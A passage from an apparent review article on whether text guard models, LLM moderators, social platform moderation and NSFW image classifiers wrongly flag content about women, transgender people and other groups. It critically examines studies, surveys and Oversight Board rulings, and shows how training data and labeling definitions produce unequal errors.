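Stranisci and colleagues also measured how often the systems agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The C4 list's kappa was 0.50 with both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge and 0.25 with Llama Guard 3. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. Among the guard models, kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard therefore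 agreed more with C4's crude word list than with Llama Guard 3, a modern guard model of about their size.

This does not prove that the guard models rely on the same words. Sentences with a listed word are often about sex, so a guard model that classified every sentence correctly would still flag many of the same ones.

### Why these are not false-positive rates

The percentages in the table are far higher than the guard models would produce on ordinary web text, because the paper calculated them from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Of 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged, each guard model labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. The paper does not break those figures down by group.

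The description of the sample also does not quite fit the numbers. The four filters' rates for sentences about men add up to only 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences passed all four filters at the thresholds used. Even so, the C4 list matched almost half of the sentences about men, which would be extraordinary in a normal sample.

Choosing sentences this way can by itself create a gap between groups. Sentences about women were more likely than sentences about men to contain a word on the C4 list (61.4% against 47.3%). A guard model that flagged sentences based only on those words, not on gender, would flag more of the sentences about women.

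We can calculate the most that vocabulary could explain of this gap if we assume that Llama Guard 3 flagged only sentences with a listed word, and flagged the same share of them for both genders. Its rate would then rise from 19.4% for men to 25.2% for women, but the actual rate for women was 30.1%. The same calculation gives rates for women of 40.6% for MD-Judge and 54.7% for Qwen3Guard, closer to the actual 43.3% and 56.5%. For transgender mentions, it gives 34.0% for Llama Guard 3, below the actual 38.1%. For the other two models, it gives slightly more than the actual rates, so vocabulary alone could account for their whole gap between transgender and cisgender mentions.

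These are upper limits, and vocabulary probably explains less, because the guard models agreed moderately with the list but also flagged sentences without listed words and passed many with them. But the remainder isn't necessarily bias, since the listed words in sentences about women may have been more explicit.

A second problem is that the rates above mix mistakes with correct flags, because nobody established which of the 72,659 sentences were harmless. If the web contains more pornography about women and transgender people than about men and cisgender people, even a perfect guard model would show gaps in the same direction.

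In the study's most extreme result, the C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9%. Most of these sentences probably came from similar pages, possibly pornographic ones, since a word list would otherwise be unlikely to match nearly all of them. Repeated text would also make the study's results look more statistically significant than they are, because its confidence intervals for group rates treat every sentence as independent.

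The verdicts also cover every kind of harm. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, sexual content made up 19.7% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts. It made up at most 6.7% of Llama Guard 3's, since it was not among that model's three largest categories. Most of Llama Guard 3's verdicts concerned intellectual property and privacy. Sexual content is probably more common among the sentences behind the group rates, because many of them contain sexual words, but the paper does not give categories by group.

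### What the annotators would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and say which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes two characters as "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". "Dyke" is a slur that many lesbians have reclaimed.

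The 91.3% doesn't mean that nine in ten guard-model flags are wrong. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so clear cases, on which every system and probably every reader would agree, were underrepresented. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text in a training set against the harm of losing it, whereas a guard model's task is to determine whether a message breaks a chat service's policy.

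The level of agreement between the students is another reason for caution. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. If they were about equally strict, these figures imply that both wanted to remove only about 9% of all 500 sentences. The 91.3% rate of keeping flagged sentences may therefore reflect how rarely both students wanted to remove any sentence, flagged or not.

Whether flagging an advertisement for sex work is an error depends on the policy being applied. All three guard models flagged a sentence promoting "call girls in Hyderabad", but a student wanted to keep it because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The students gave this kind of reason for keeping 22 sentences. They wanted to remove 41 others because the text presented sex workers as a sexual commodity. A company that forbids sexual solicitation would consider the flag on the Hyderabad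 sentence correct. No filter had flagged that sentence, so it should not be in the group rates, but more explicit advertisements presumably are. If most of them mention women, they raise the rate for women even when the guard model makes no error.

### Statements known to be harmless

Other researchers have started from statements that people had already judged harmless. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven existing benchmarks. One of these, ToxiGen, consists of statements about social groups that people rated for toxicity. Hu used 100 statements with low ratings and 100 with high ones.

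| Model | Harmless statements flagged | Toxic statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% |

These are real false-positive rates, and they range from almost none of the harmless statements to almost all of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless statement that described coming out to one's parents as the hardest but most freeing thing the writer had ever done. Gemma-2-9B did not flag it. OLMo-2-7B had a false-positive rate of 1%, but it also missed most of the toxic statements, so its low rate doesn't show that it can tell harmless statements from toxic ones.

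The exact rates depend partly on how Hu asked the question, which was to have the models choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag). When Hu swapped the letters on another benchmark, made of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and matching harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33%. All six models are also small, and several are about two years old.

Averaged over six of the benchmarks, the false-positive rates of dedicated guard models ranged from 3.8% for ShieldGemma to 18.7% for Aegis, compared with 32.9% for the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of the harmless items, but it flagged 30.1% of the sentences about women in the Common Crawl study, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of text. Some guard models with low false-positive rates also missed more of the harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma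 missed 50.2%.

Hu does not report errors by group. A model that flags 94% of harmless statements about groups is too strict, but we cannot tell from this figure whether it is stricter about lesbians than about Muslims. ToxiGen also concerns hate, so a model that flags the coming-out statement may not have classified it as sexual content.

Swapping only the identity word in a sentence allows a comparison between groups. Wang and Song (2026) did this for hate speech with four recent Chinese models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They used 421 sentence templates, 96 of them harmless, and filled each with seven groups, including women, gay people and transgender people. From each group's error rate, they subtracted the average error rate of the other six groups on the same templates.

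Most of the apparent gaps in false positives disappeared when groups were compared on identical templates. On the full benchmark, for example, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which appear in the benchmark only for some groups.

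Two of the models made the opposite error with women, missing hateful statements about them more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. They tended to explain the statements they missed as personal dislike. The study found no general tendency to flag harmless mentions of women as hate speech.

This test is the best evidence that identity words alone need not trigger false positives in current models. But it used only 96 harmless templates, so it could miss a gap of one or two percentage points. A model could also treat "lesbian" as neutral when checking for hate speech but as suggestive when checking for sexual content. A filter that reacts to reclaimed slurs still removes more harmless text by the people who use them, just as an image filter that reacts to bras removes more harmless pictures of women.

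### The sexual category on its own

Guard models and moderation services usually report which rule a text seems to break, but they categorize sexual material differently. *BingoGuard* (2025) separates "sexual content" from "sex-related crime". According to *Digital Guardians* (2025), OpenAI's moderation service has eleven categories, including one for sexual content and another for sexual content involving minors. One guard model might flag an escort advertisement as sexual content and another might flag it as a crime, so only the first would include it in its count of sexual flags.

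*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that labels a text safe or unsafe and also assigns it to categories of harm. The sexual category covers suggestive as well as explicit text. If the model assigns any harmful category, the text is labeled unsafe, even if the model's initial label was "safe". This rule slightly improved the model's average score on prompts, but lowered its score by 4 points on a benchmark from OpenAI, where it added false positives on borderline text.

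A sexual category that was too sensitive to the word "lesbian" could therefore block a harmless prompt by itself. Zaratiana and colleagues say they still need to reduce the model's sensitivity to harmless trigger words, but they don't say which words. The model was trained on labels written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so it may also have picked up GPT-4.1's standard for what counts as suggestive.

None of these studies reports false positives in the sexual category by group. *Digital Guardians*, which tested OpenAI's service on comments in German newspapers, used only the overall flag, not the category flags. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through the same service and several chat models. The systems flagged or refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the pages on average, which suggests that encyclopedic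 writing about social issues seldom triggers them. These averages combine all topics and kinds of harm.

A direct test would be easy to run because the service returns a separate score and a yes-or-no flag for sexual content, as Dai and colleagues explain. A tester could send it several hundred harmless sentences about doctor's visits, dating or swimming, each in versions about a man, a woman, a transgender woman and a lesbian, and compare the sexual scores. The tester could then use the flags to calculate each group's false-positive rate at OpenAI's threshold, and the scores to calculate how the gap between groups would change if a customer set a different threshold.

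## Removals on social platforms: surveys, test posts and appeals

Social platforms combine sexual content filters with user reports, human reviewers and appeals. Outsiders usually see only that a post has disappeared. Researchers have tried to infer how these decisions are made by asking users what they lost or by tracking pictures to see which ones are removed. In a few appeals, the platform has had to explain how it made the decision.

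### What a paid panel reported

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 US adults through Prolific, which pays people to answer questionnaires. They deliberately recruited more transgender people, people of color, LGBTQ people and conservatives than a random sample would contain. They asked respondents whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

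| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |

After adjusting for age, income, race, politics and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for transgender respondents as for other respondents, and 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates. Black respondents lost accounts more often than white respondents (16% against 10%), but the difference in lost content was not statistically significant.

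Women in the survey were not significantly more likely than men to have content removed. Their estimated odds were 1.2 times men's, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.69, so a moderate gap is still possible. Because the survey covered every kind of removal, including Covid posts and copyright claims, it could easily miss a gap in sexual content alone, and its result doesn't contradict the gaps in image classifiers.

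The survey also counted people rather than posts, and people who post more have more chances to have something removed. Suppose every post carries the same small risk of removal, and 26% of cisgender respondents have something removed as a result. In a group that posted twice as much, the share would be 45%, almost exactly the figure for transgender respondents. Haimson and colleagues did not adjust for how much people posted, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

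### Why conservatives' removals complicate the picture

The survey found high removal rates among conservatives as well as transgender people, but a high removal rate alone doesn't show that moderation is biased against a group. To find out what the platforms had removed, Haimson and colleagues ran a second survey and analyzed answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account. Two of the researchers compared the participants' descriptions with the platforms' rules.

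Conservatives more often described removals of false information (14 of 70, compared with 2 of 66 transgender participants), hate speech and posts about Covid. Black participants more often described removals of posts about racism. The researchers conclude that moderation of conservatives mostly worked as intended, while transgender and Black participants often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into "gray areas", where it was unclear whether a post should be removed.

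For sexual content, the researchers separated posts that followed the rules from posts that broke them. The table shows how many participants described each kind of removal. Some participants belong to more than one group.

| Group | Removed as adult but followed the rules | Adult content that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender (66 people) | 14 | 3 |
| Black (100 people) | 8 | 11 |
| Conservative (70 people) | 2 | 10 |

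One transgender participant had posted a shirtless selfie on Tumblr with tape over the chest, which Tumblr's rules allowed. Another had linked to an educational blog about genital surgery. A third had several cat videos removed as "inappropriate sexual content".

This is the most direct survey evidence that platforms mistake transgender people's harmless posts for sexual ones. But the comparison, like precision, depends on how much rule-breaking adult content each group posted.

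The researchers also relied on participants' descriptions of the posts, which they never saw themselves. Someone who disagrees with a removal will probably describe the post as innocent. The researchers state that they are all politically liberal and focus on the concerns of oppressed groups. Their views could affect how they classify a post such as "Men are trash", which they place in the gray area although a rule against insulting any gender would cover it. Those views matter less for deciding whether a taped chest counts as nudity.

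The finding about conservatives has a statistical weakness too. The researchers decided to recruit more conservatives partly because early results suggested this group lost more content. Checking the results before deciding how many people to recruit makes a chance finding more likely, and the difference in lost content between conservatives and moderates was only just significant.

### Surveys within affected communities

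Salty, a newsletter by and for women, transgender and nonbinary people, began collecting reports of removals after Instagram blocked its advertisements as sexual solicitation in 2019. Its second report, *Censorship of Marginalized Communities on Instagram* (Smith, Haimson and colleagues, 2021), analyzed answers from 223 members of Salty's own community. About 62% had lost content on Instagram, compared with 29% in the Prolific panel, although the two surveys asked different questions.

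Of the transgender and nonbinary respondents, 70% had lost content, compared with 58% of cisgender respondents. The percentages imply groups of 76 and 143 people, small enough that the 12-point gap could be due to chance. Plus-sized respondents were slightly less likely than others to have lost content (59% against 63%). The largest gap was between sex workers (84%) and everyone else (54%). That gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but sex workers presumably post more material that breaks Instagram's rules.

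Smith and colleagues expect the gaps to be wider in the general population, because many people in their comparison groups were marginalized in some other way. That is plausible, but people who had trouble with Instagram were more likely to answer a survey about it. If this was especially true of transgender people, the survey overstates their gap.

*Posting Into the Void* (2020) reports on a survey by Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and their allies. The collective distributed the survey in 2020 through Twitter, Instagram and personal contacts, and the 262 respondents were mostly sex workers, activists or both. Of those who had done sex work, 67% had lost a post and 41% had lost an account, compared with 46% and 22% of the others. The survey had no comparison group from the general public. It may also have missed the people most affected, since someone banned from both Twitter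 and Instagram is unlikely to see a link posted there.

Of the people who lost an account, 7% of the sex workers got it back, compared with 45% of the others. Judging by the percentages, that 45% was only five people out of eleven.

The collective also asked about shadowbans, in which a platform hides somebody's posts from other users without saying so. Of the respondents who had done sex work, 70% reported a shadowban, against 35% of those who had not. This comparison is more useful than the report's best-known figure, 51% for people who are both sex workers and activists, which is easy to misread. The report's other numbers show that 51% is this group's share of all respondents who reported a shadowban, so it depends on how many people in the group took the survey.

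Users can usually infer a shadowban only from a drop in views or from failed searches, and the platforms denied using shadowbans. *The Shadowban Cycle* (Are, 2021) describes the practice from personal experience of posting about pole dancing on Instagram. Griffin (2024) interviewed queer Instagram users in Berlin for *The Heteronormative Male Gaze*, and they felt that the platform's rules on sexual content favored the perspective of straight men. Such accounts show what users experience and how they adapt, but they can't show how often shadowbans happen.

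### Which pictures vanished from Instagram

Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019), in *The Rule of Law on Instagram*, avoided the problems of memory and self-selection by tracking pictures on the platform directly. Every six hours, their software collected the 20 newest pictures under each of 14 hashtags, including #girl, #curvy, #skinny and #stretchmarks. About a month later, it checked whether each picture was still online, and 19.8% of the 120,866 pictures were not.

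The researchers then examined 9,582 of these pictures by hand, choosing about equal numbers of vanished and surviving ones. They excluded close-ups of faces and anything Instagram's rules explicitly prohibited, which left 4,944 pictures of women's bodies. They sorted the women by size using a standard scale of ten photographs, then corrected for having included so many vanished pictures.

| Body size | Pictures | Estimated share that vanished |
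|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 3,879 | 24.1% |
| Mid-range | 524 | 16.9% |
| Overweight | 541 | 11.4% |
| All | 4,944 | 22% |

News stories had accused Instagram of removing pictures of larger women but not of thin women. The study found the opposite, which surprised the researchers. The label "underweight" is somewhat misleading because the group includes women who match one of the two photographs that the scale classifies as average.

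The 22% is the share of apparently rule-abiding pictures that disappeared for any reason, as Witt and colleagues' table shows, although they sometimes describe it as a share of removed images. Instagram doesn't tell visitors whether the platform removed a picture or the user deleted or archived it, so the 22% is an upper limit on the false-positive rate for these pictures.

The true rate is probably far lower than 22%. Pictures of women that followed the rules disappeared about as often as pictures in the whole collection, which included some that broke the rules. If moderation of nudity had caused most of the disappearances, the rule-abiding pictures should have disappeared less often. This suggests that many users deleted their own pictures. Meta recently estimated that mistaken removals affect fewer than one in 1,000 posts, but its estimate covers a later period and all kinds of content.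 Still, the gap between 0.1% and 22% shows how little the study narrows down the rate.

User deletions could also explain the difference by body size, if people who post pictures of thin women curate their profiles more strictly. The researchers suggest other possibilities, including that more people see and report these pictures or that Instagram had become especially protective of body-positive posts. Because they coded only pictures of women, they can't tell whether Instagram treated women differently from men.

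The same method would work better on YouTube, which shows visitors whether the user or the platform took a video down. On Instagram, researchers could publish test posts from their own accounts, so they would know that the user hadn't deleted any missing post. The Guardian's LinkedIn test worked this way, but it was tiny and measured views rather than removals. A larger test should spread its pictures over many accounts, because one flag may affect how a platform treats an account's later posts.

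### Three harmless posts that Meta removed

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions on appeal. Meta has to follow its rulings on individual posts but can reject its wider recommendations. The board can ask Meta questions that outside researchers can't, so its decisions show which system acted and under which rule.

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021) concerns a picture that a user in Brazil posted on Instagram in October 2020, during a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Meta prohibited such nudity but made an explicit exception for breast cancer awareness. A nudity classifier failed to recognize the words "breast cancer", written on the picture in Portuguese, and removed the post without human involvement.

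The user's appeal to the company failed. The company restored the post only in December, after the board had selected the case, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board disagreed, partly because the user had lost the post for the rest of the campaign month, and overturned the removal.

The Oversight Board also concluded that inaccurate automation would probably harm women disproportionately, because the rules restrict female nipples and not male ones. This could happen even if the classifier isn't biased. A man showing his chest needs no exception, so if a classifier can't recognize exceptions, the images it wrongly removes for this reason will be mainly of women.

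Meta responded by improving Instagram's ability to detect text about breast cancer. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), over 30 days in early 2023 the change sent an additional 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed automatically. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so not all 2,500 would necessarily have been mistaken removals, but the number suggests that the Brazilian post was far from an isolated case.

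Human reviewers played a larger part in the case behind the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023). A couple in the United States who identify as transgender and nonbinary posted two pictures of themselves on Instagram, in 2021 and 2022, bare-chested with their nipples covered by tape or hands. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations toward surgery to give one partner a flatter chest.

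An automated system first rated the 2021 post as unlikely to break the rules. Three users then reported it, and human reviewers found nothing wrong. After a fourth report, another reviewer removed it for sexual solicitation. Automated systems flagged the 2022 post twice, and reviewers cleared it both times. After the systems flagged it a third time, a reviewer removed it. Reviewers rejected the couple's appeals over both posts.

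Repeated reviews like these make a wrongful removal more likely, since a decision to leave a post up doesn't protect it from the next review. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes 5% of the harmless posts they see. A harmless post then has a 5% chance of removal if it is reviewed once, and about a 19% chance if it goes through four separate reviews.

Human review may not correct a filter's unequal errors. If a filter sends 1% of one group's harmless posts to reviewers and 3% of another's, and the reviewers wrongly remove 5% of what they receive from either group, the second group still loses three times as large a share of its harmless posts. Review reduces the number of people affected but doesn't change the ratio between the groups.

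Meta told the board that both removals were "enforcement errors" and restored the posts. The board overturned the original decisions and recommended that Meta replace its nudity policy with criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender. It also asked Meta to narrow its internal guidance on solicitation. Gizmodo reported after the ruling that Meta had by then fully adopted only about 40 of the board's more than 130 recommendations.

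The Oversight Board supported its decision by citing research by Haimson, Witt, Salty and their colleagues as showing that errors under these policies disproportionately affect women and LGBTQI+ people. The research offers some support for this claim about transgender people, but the claim is too strong for women. Witt and colleagues did not compare women with men, and Haimson and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The board disclosed that one of its members had co-written one of the studies.

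### Mistaken flags and unequal rules

The classifier in the breast cancer case misapplied a rule that a person reading the words on the picture would probably have applied correctly. A better classifier would have prevented that removal, but it might not have prevented the removal of the couple's posts, because Meta's instructions to its reviewers were part of the problem.

Meta's public rule against implicit solicitation applied only to posts that combined an offer or request for sex with something sexually suggestive. Its internal guidance was much broader. It counted a link to a social media profile or subscription website as an offer, and it listed bare female breasts covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose, even though Meta's nudity policy allowed topless pictures with covered nipples. A reviewer who followed this guidance literally could remove a request for surgery donations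 as an offer of sex. Meta acknowledged that the guidance could lead to such removals, even when a model only tagged the photographer.

Under the public rule, both posts were harmless and removing them was wrong, but a reviewer who took the couple for women could reasonably have thought removal was correct under the internal guidance. An audit that checked reviewers only against the internal guidance might miss such mistakes.

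Some unequal removals follow the platform's rules correctly. If a woman and a man each post an ordinary topless photograph, a filter that applied Meta's policy perfectly would remove hers and keep his. Neither decision would count as a false positive, so the filter could have the same false-positive rate for women and men and still remove far more pictures of women. A more accurate filter would only enforce the rule more consistently, so anyone who objects to this has to argue for changing the rule.

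The same policy also makes accurate filtering harder. Meta told the board that uncovered female-looking nipples were acceptable when the post was explicitly about a nonbinary person or a transgender man. An identical picture from a cisgender woman would break the rule. A classifier given only the picture can't distinguish these posts, and a reviewer has to guess from the caption, the hashtags and the person's appearance. Meta instructed reviewers to apply the stricter rule when the context was unclear and the person looked female, which means doubtful cases are decided against women and against transgender and nonbinary people whom a reviewer perceives as women.

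### The data that would give a false-positive rate

Platforms often publish how many removals they reverse on appeal, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report this along with the number of complaints they receive. A reversal rate measures mistakes well only if the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and the platform judges their appeals correctly. Meta had already rejected appeals for all three posts that reached the Oversight Board, so they would have counted as correct removals in reversal statistics collected at that stage.

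The appeal results in the Salty survey are also hard to interpret. Only 8% of respondents who appealed a removal got their content back. This could mean that most of the removals were justified or that Instagram handled appeals badly, and many respondents said they had received no answer. Comparing reversal rates between groups would be even harder, because a group that expects to lose may appeal only its strongest cases.

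In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board recommended a better source of information: a regular audit of a representative sample of automated removals. If people checked those removals carefully, the audit would show what share were mistakes, whether or not anyone had appealed. This would measure the filter's precision. To calculate each group's false-positive rate, a platform would also need to estimate how many harmless posts that group publishes.

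The following invented figures show how a platform could combine the two.

| | Cisgender women | Transgender women |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed as sexual in a month | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that an audit finds to be mistakes | 10% | 20% |
| Estimated mistaken removals | 4,000 | 200 |
| Estimated harmless posts | 10 million | 100,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.04% | 0.2% |

In this example, cisgender women have 20 times as many posts mistakenly removed as transgender women, but a harmless post by a transgender woman is five times as likely to be removed. Auditing removals takes much less work than searching a random sample of all posts for mistakes, because at a false-positive rate of 0.04%, an auditor would have to check about 250,000 harmless posts to find 100 mistakes.

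These would be error rates for the whole moderation process. To measure the filter alone, the platform would also have to count flags that human reviewers overruled, such as the first two on the couple's 2022 post, and posts that it hid without removing. It would need to record whether a machine or a person made the final decision, since otherwise it couldn't tell a biased reviewer from a biased classifier.

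The hardest part may be learning who belongs to which group. Platforms don't reliably know whether a user is transgender, and many users would not want them to. Guessing from photographs would repeat the problem with perceived gender in the image tests. A safer approach would be to recruit volunteers who describe their own identity and share their posts and moderation records with independent researchers. The researchers could then count harmless posts as well as removals, which none of the surveys did. They could also judge the posts themselves, without knowing who wrote them or what the platform decided.

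## How training data and labeling rules produce unequal errors

A classifier's errors depend on the examples its developers collected, the definitions they gave labelers, how the labelers applied those definitions, and the threshold the operator chose. Any of these can make a filter flag one group's harmless pictures more often than another's, and the remedy depends on which one is responsible. For example, adding pictures of clothed women to the training data would do nothing about a rule that bans female nipples.

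### Women in the sexual examples

The usual explanation for the higher false-positive rate on pictures of women is that women appear in more of the sexual pictures online, so a classifier learns to treat signs of femininity as signs of sexual content. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of sexual and harmless pictures, and women appear in 80% of the sexual ones and 40% of the harmless ones, with men in the rest. Two thirds of the women's pictures in the training data are then sexual, but only a quarter of the men's. The classifier will be right more often on this data if it gives ambiguous pictures of women higher scores for sexual content than ambiguous pictures of men.

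If women also appeared in 80% of the harmless pictures, half of each gender's pictures would be sexual, and gender would not help the classifier predict whether a picture is sexual. Gender helps only when women's share differs between the sexual and the harmless examples, so a developer could remove the cue by adding harmless pictures of women.

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited the most widely used part of ImageNet, 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Their software counted almost three times as many men as women (73,746 against 26,840). They then ran an NSFW classifier with the same five categories as NSFW-CNN, added up its scores for porn, hentai and "sexy", and averaged the sums for each ImageNet category. The highest averages were for bikinis (0.86), two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), miniskirts (0.62) and bras (0.61). The people in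 these five ImageNet categories were mostly young women.

So most of the pictures that score as sexual can be of women even when the collection has far more men. But the scores came from a classifier that may itself be biased, so they cannot establish that the pictures are sexual. For the bikini pictures to average 0.86, at least seven in ten must have scored above 0.5, which would be enough for a flag under *DiffusionDB*'s rule. Yet five volunteers reviewed about 7,000 pictures from the high-scoring categories and unanimously judged only 61 to be voyeuristic, pornographic or showing exposed private parts. This strict standard excluded merely suggestive pictures. Even so, the high averages seem to reflect swimwear and underwear much more than pornography.

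ImageNet matters here because some filters are first trained on it. According to Riccio and colleagues, the developers of OpenNSFW2 trained their network on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and then on a private set of NSFW images. Training on ImageNet didn't necessarily produce a gender gap, since OpenNSFW2 flagged male and female nudes at about the same rate overall. But results on nudes are a poor guide to how the filter classifies a woman in a bikini.

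Journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle searched Google for pictures of women of different nationalities and ran the results through Google's own SafeSearch tool (*'Racy' women on Google image search*, 2021). The tool tagged over 40% of the pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women as likely to be racy, compared with 5% for German women and 4% for American women.

These percentages don't show whether the bias is in the pictures or the classifier. SafeSearch would produce the same pattern if it gave Latin American women higher scores than other women in the same clothes and poses. The journalists reviewed by hand every picture tagged as racy and decided that the results were still useful, but the article doesn't report how many tags they disagreed with.

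Two of their other results are harder to attribute to the classifier. A search for "Brazilian women" returned 41 racy pictures out of 100, and the same phrase in Portuguese returned 9. Both searches should mostly show Brazilians, so a classifier's reaction to how Brazilian women look would not easily explain the gap. The journalists also counted results that linked to websites that objectify women, such as "mail-order bride" agencies. They identified these sites by keyword and checked them by hand, without using SafeSearch. They found 61 among the first 100 results for Ukrainian women and 16 for German women. Google acknowledged that its results reflected negative stereotypes on the web. The investigation did not cover men, so it is evidence of a skew between nationalities, not genders.

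Captions show a similar skew. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* cites a Bloomberg News finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. The pictures a model generates also give clues about its training data. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion models cropped 54% of their pictures of nude men at the waist and gave some of the men female genitals, while every nude woman had female genitals. A plausible reason is that the training data contained many more fully nude women than fully nude men.

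This evidence is all indirect because it concerns the web and collections drawn from it. Riccio and colleagues note that NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector all relied on proprietary data, so outsiders cannot count the women in the sexual and harmless examples. The heatmaps that centered on women's faces are what we would expect if a classifier had learned to use femininity as a cue, but they do not show where it learned to do so.

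Measuring exposed skin would help show whether a gap between a classifier's scores for women and men comes from the pictures or from the classifier. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which studies sexualization in generated images, uses software to divide each person into body skin, face, clothing and hair, and calculates what share of the visible person is bare skin below the face. It leaves facial skin out of that share because a close-up portrait would otherwise count as heavily exposed. A tester could compare the classifier's scores for images of women and men with the same share of bare skin. Any remaining gap could not come from the amount of skin, though it could still come from pose or from which parts were bare.

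The comparison would also show how far classifiers have moved from the earliest filters, which mostly counted skin-colored pixels. Riccio and colleagues note that those filters often misclassified people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies. But a man in swimming trunks usually shows more skin than a woman in a swimsuit, so a filter that only counted skin should, if anything, flag more men at the beach. If a filter wrongly flags women more often, the cause is probably something besides the amount of skin, such as a learned cue or a definition of sexual content that treats women and men differently.

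### Definitions that treat chests differently

Developers have to tell labelers what counts as sexual, and many of the definitions in use depend on the gender of the person pictured. Meta prohibits "visible female nipples, except in a breastfeeding or act of protest context", with other exceptions, including medical pictures. The rule doesn't include male nipples. Meta may also restrict who sees the pictures it allows. For example, it tells advertisers that ads showing female nipples in medical or breastfeeding contexts should target only adults.

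Companies that sell filters make the same distinction. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sorts images into a hierarchy of labels. In the version described in AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, "Exposed Female Nipple" is in the top-level category "Explicit" with genitals, while "Exposed Male Nipple" is in a milder category with kissing on the lips. A customer who blocks everything labeled "Explicit" will therefore block topless women but allow topless men, perhaps without having decided to.

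Hive, another vendor, has two broad classes for sexual pictures. Its *Visual Moderation* lists "female nipples" under the stricter class, "general_nsfw", and "shirtless men" under the milder one, "general_suggestive". A topless woman who covers her nipples with her hands also falls under "general_suggestive", provided her buttocks aren't fully visible.

Other parts of these definitions are more even between men and women. AWS has matching labels for women's and men's swimwear, and Hive counts any "person wearing only underwear or swimwear" as suggestive. But Hive also offers separate classes for bras, panties, cleavage and miniskirts, which let a customer filter women's clothing in more detail or make exceptions for it. For instance, Hive suggests that a platform allowing swimwear could let through suggestive pictures that also score above 0.9 for female swimwear.

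According to Google's *Class SafeSearchAnnotation*, racy content may include "skimpy or sheer clothing, strategically covered nudity, lewd or provocative poses". This definition doesn't mention gender, but someone must still decide which clothes are skimpy and which poses are provocative. If labelers apply those words more readily to women than to men, the classifier will learn that unequal standard.

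A definition can also show that a particular flag is a mistake. Hive's bra class excludes bras that nobody is wearing. Microsoft's tool gave Gianluca Mauro a raciness score of 99% when he held a bra next to his bare chest. Under a definition like Hive's, the bra should not have affected the score.

An unequal rule can produce more mistakes about pictures of women, as well as banning more of them. Suppose a classifier mistakes a covered chest for a bare one in 2% of beach pictures, for women and men alike. If the rule bans only female nipples, the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the pictures of women but almost none of the pictures of men, because bare male chests are allowed.

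The main exception is a man whom the classifier mistakes for a woman. The filter will flag a trans man's bare-chested picture, which the rule allows, if it misjudges his gender. Cisgender men who look less typically masculine run the same risk, which might explain why many of the men Leu and colleagues found among the false positives looked feminine or gender-nonconforming.

Unequal definitions are the best-documented cause, since anyone can read them. But they apply mainly to nudity and near-nudity, so they can't explain why a classifier would flag a fully dressed woman who is eating or playing sports.

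### Who decides what is sexual

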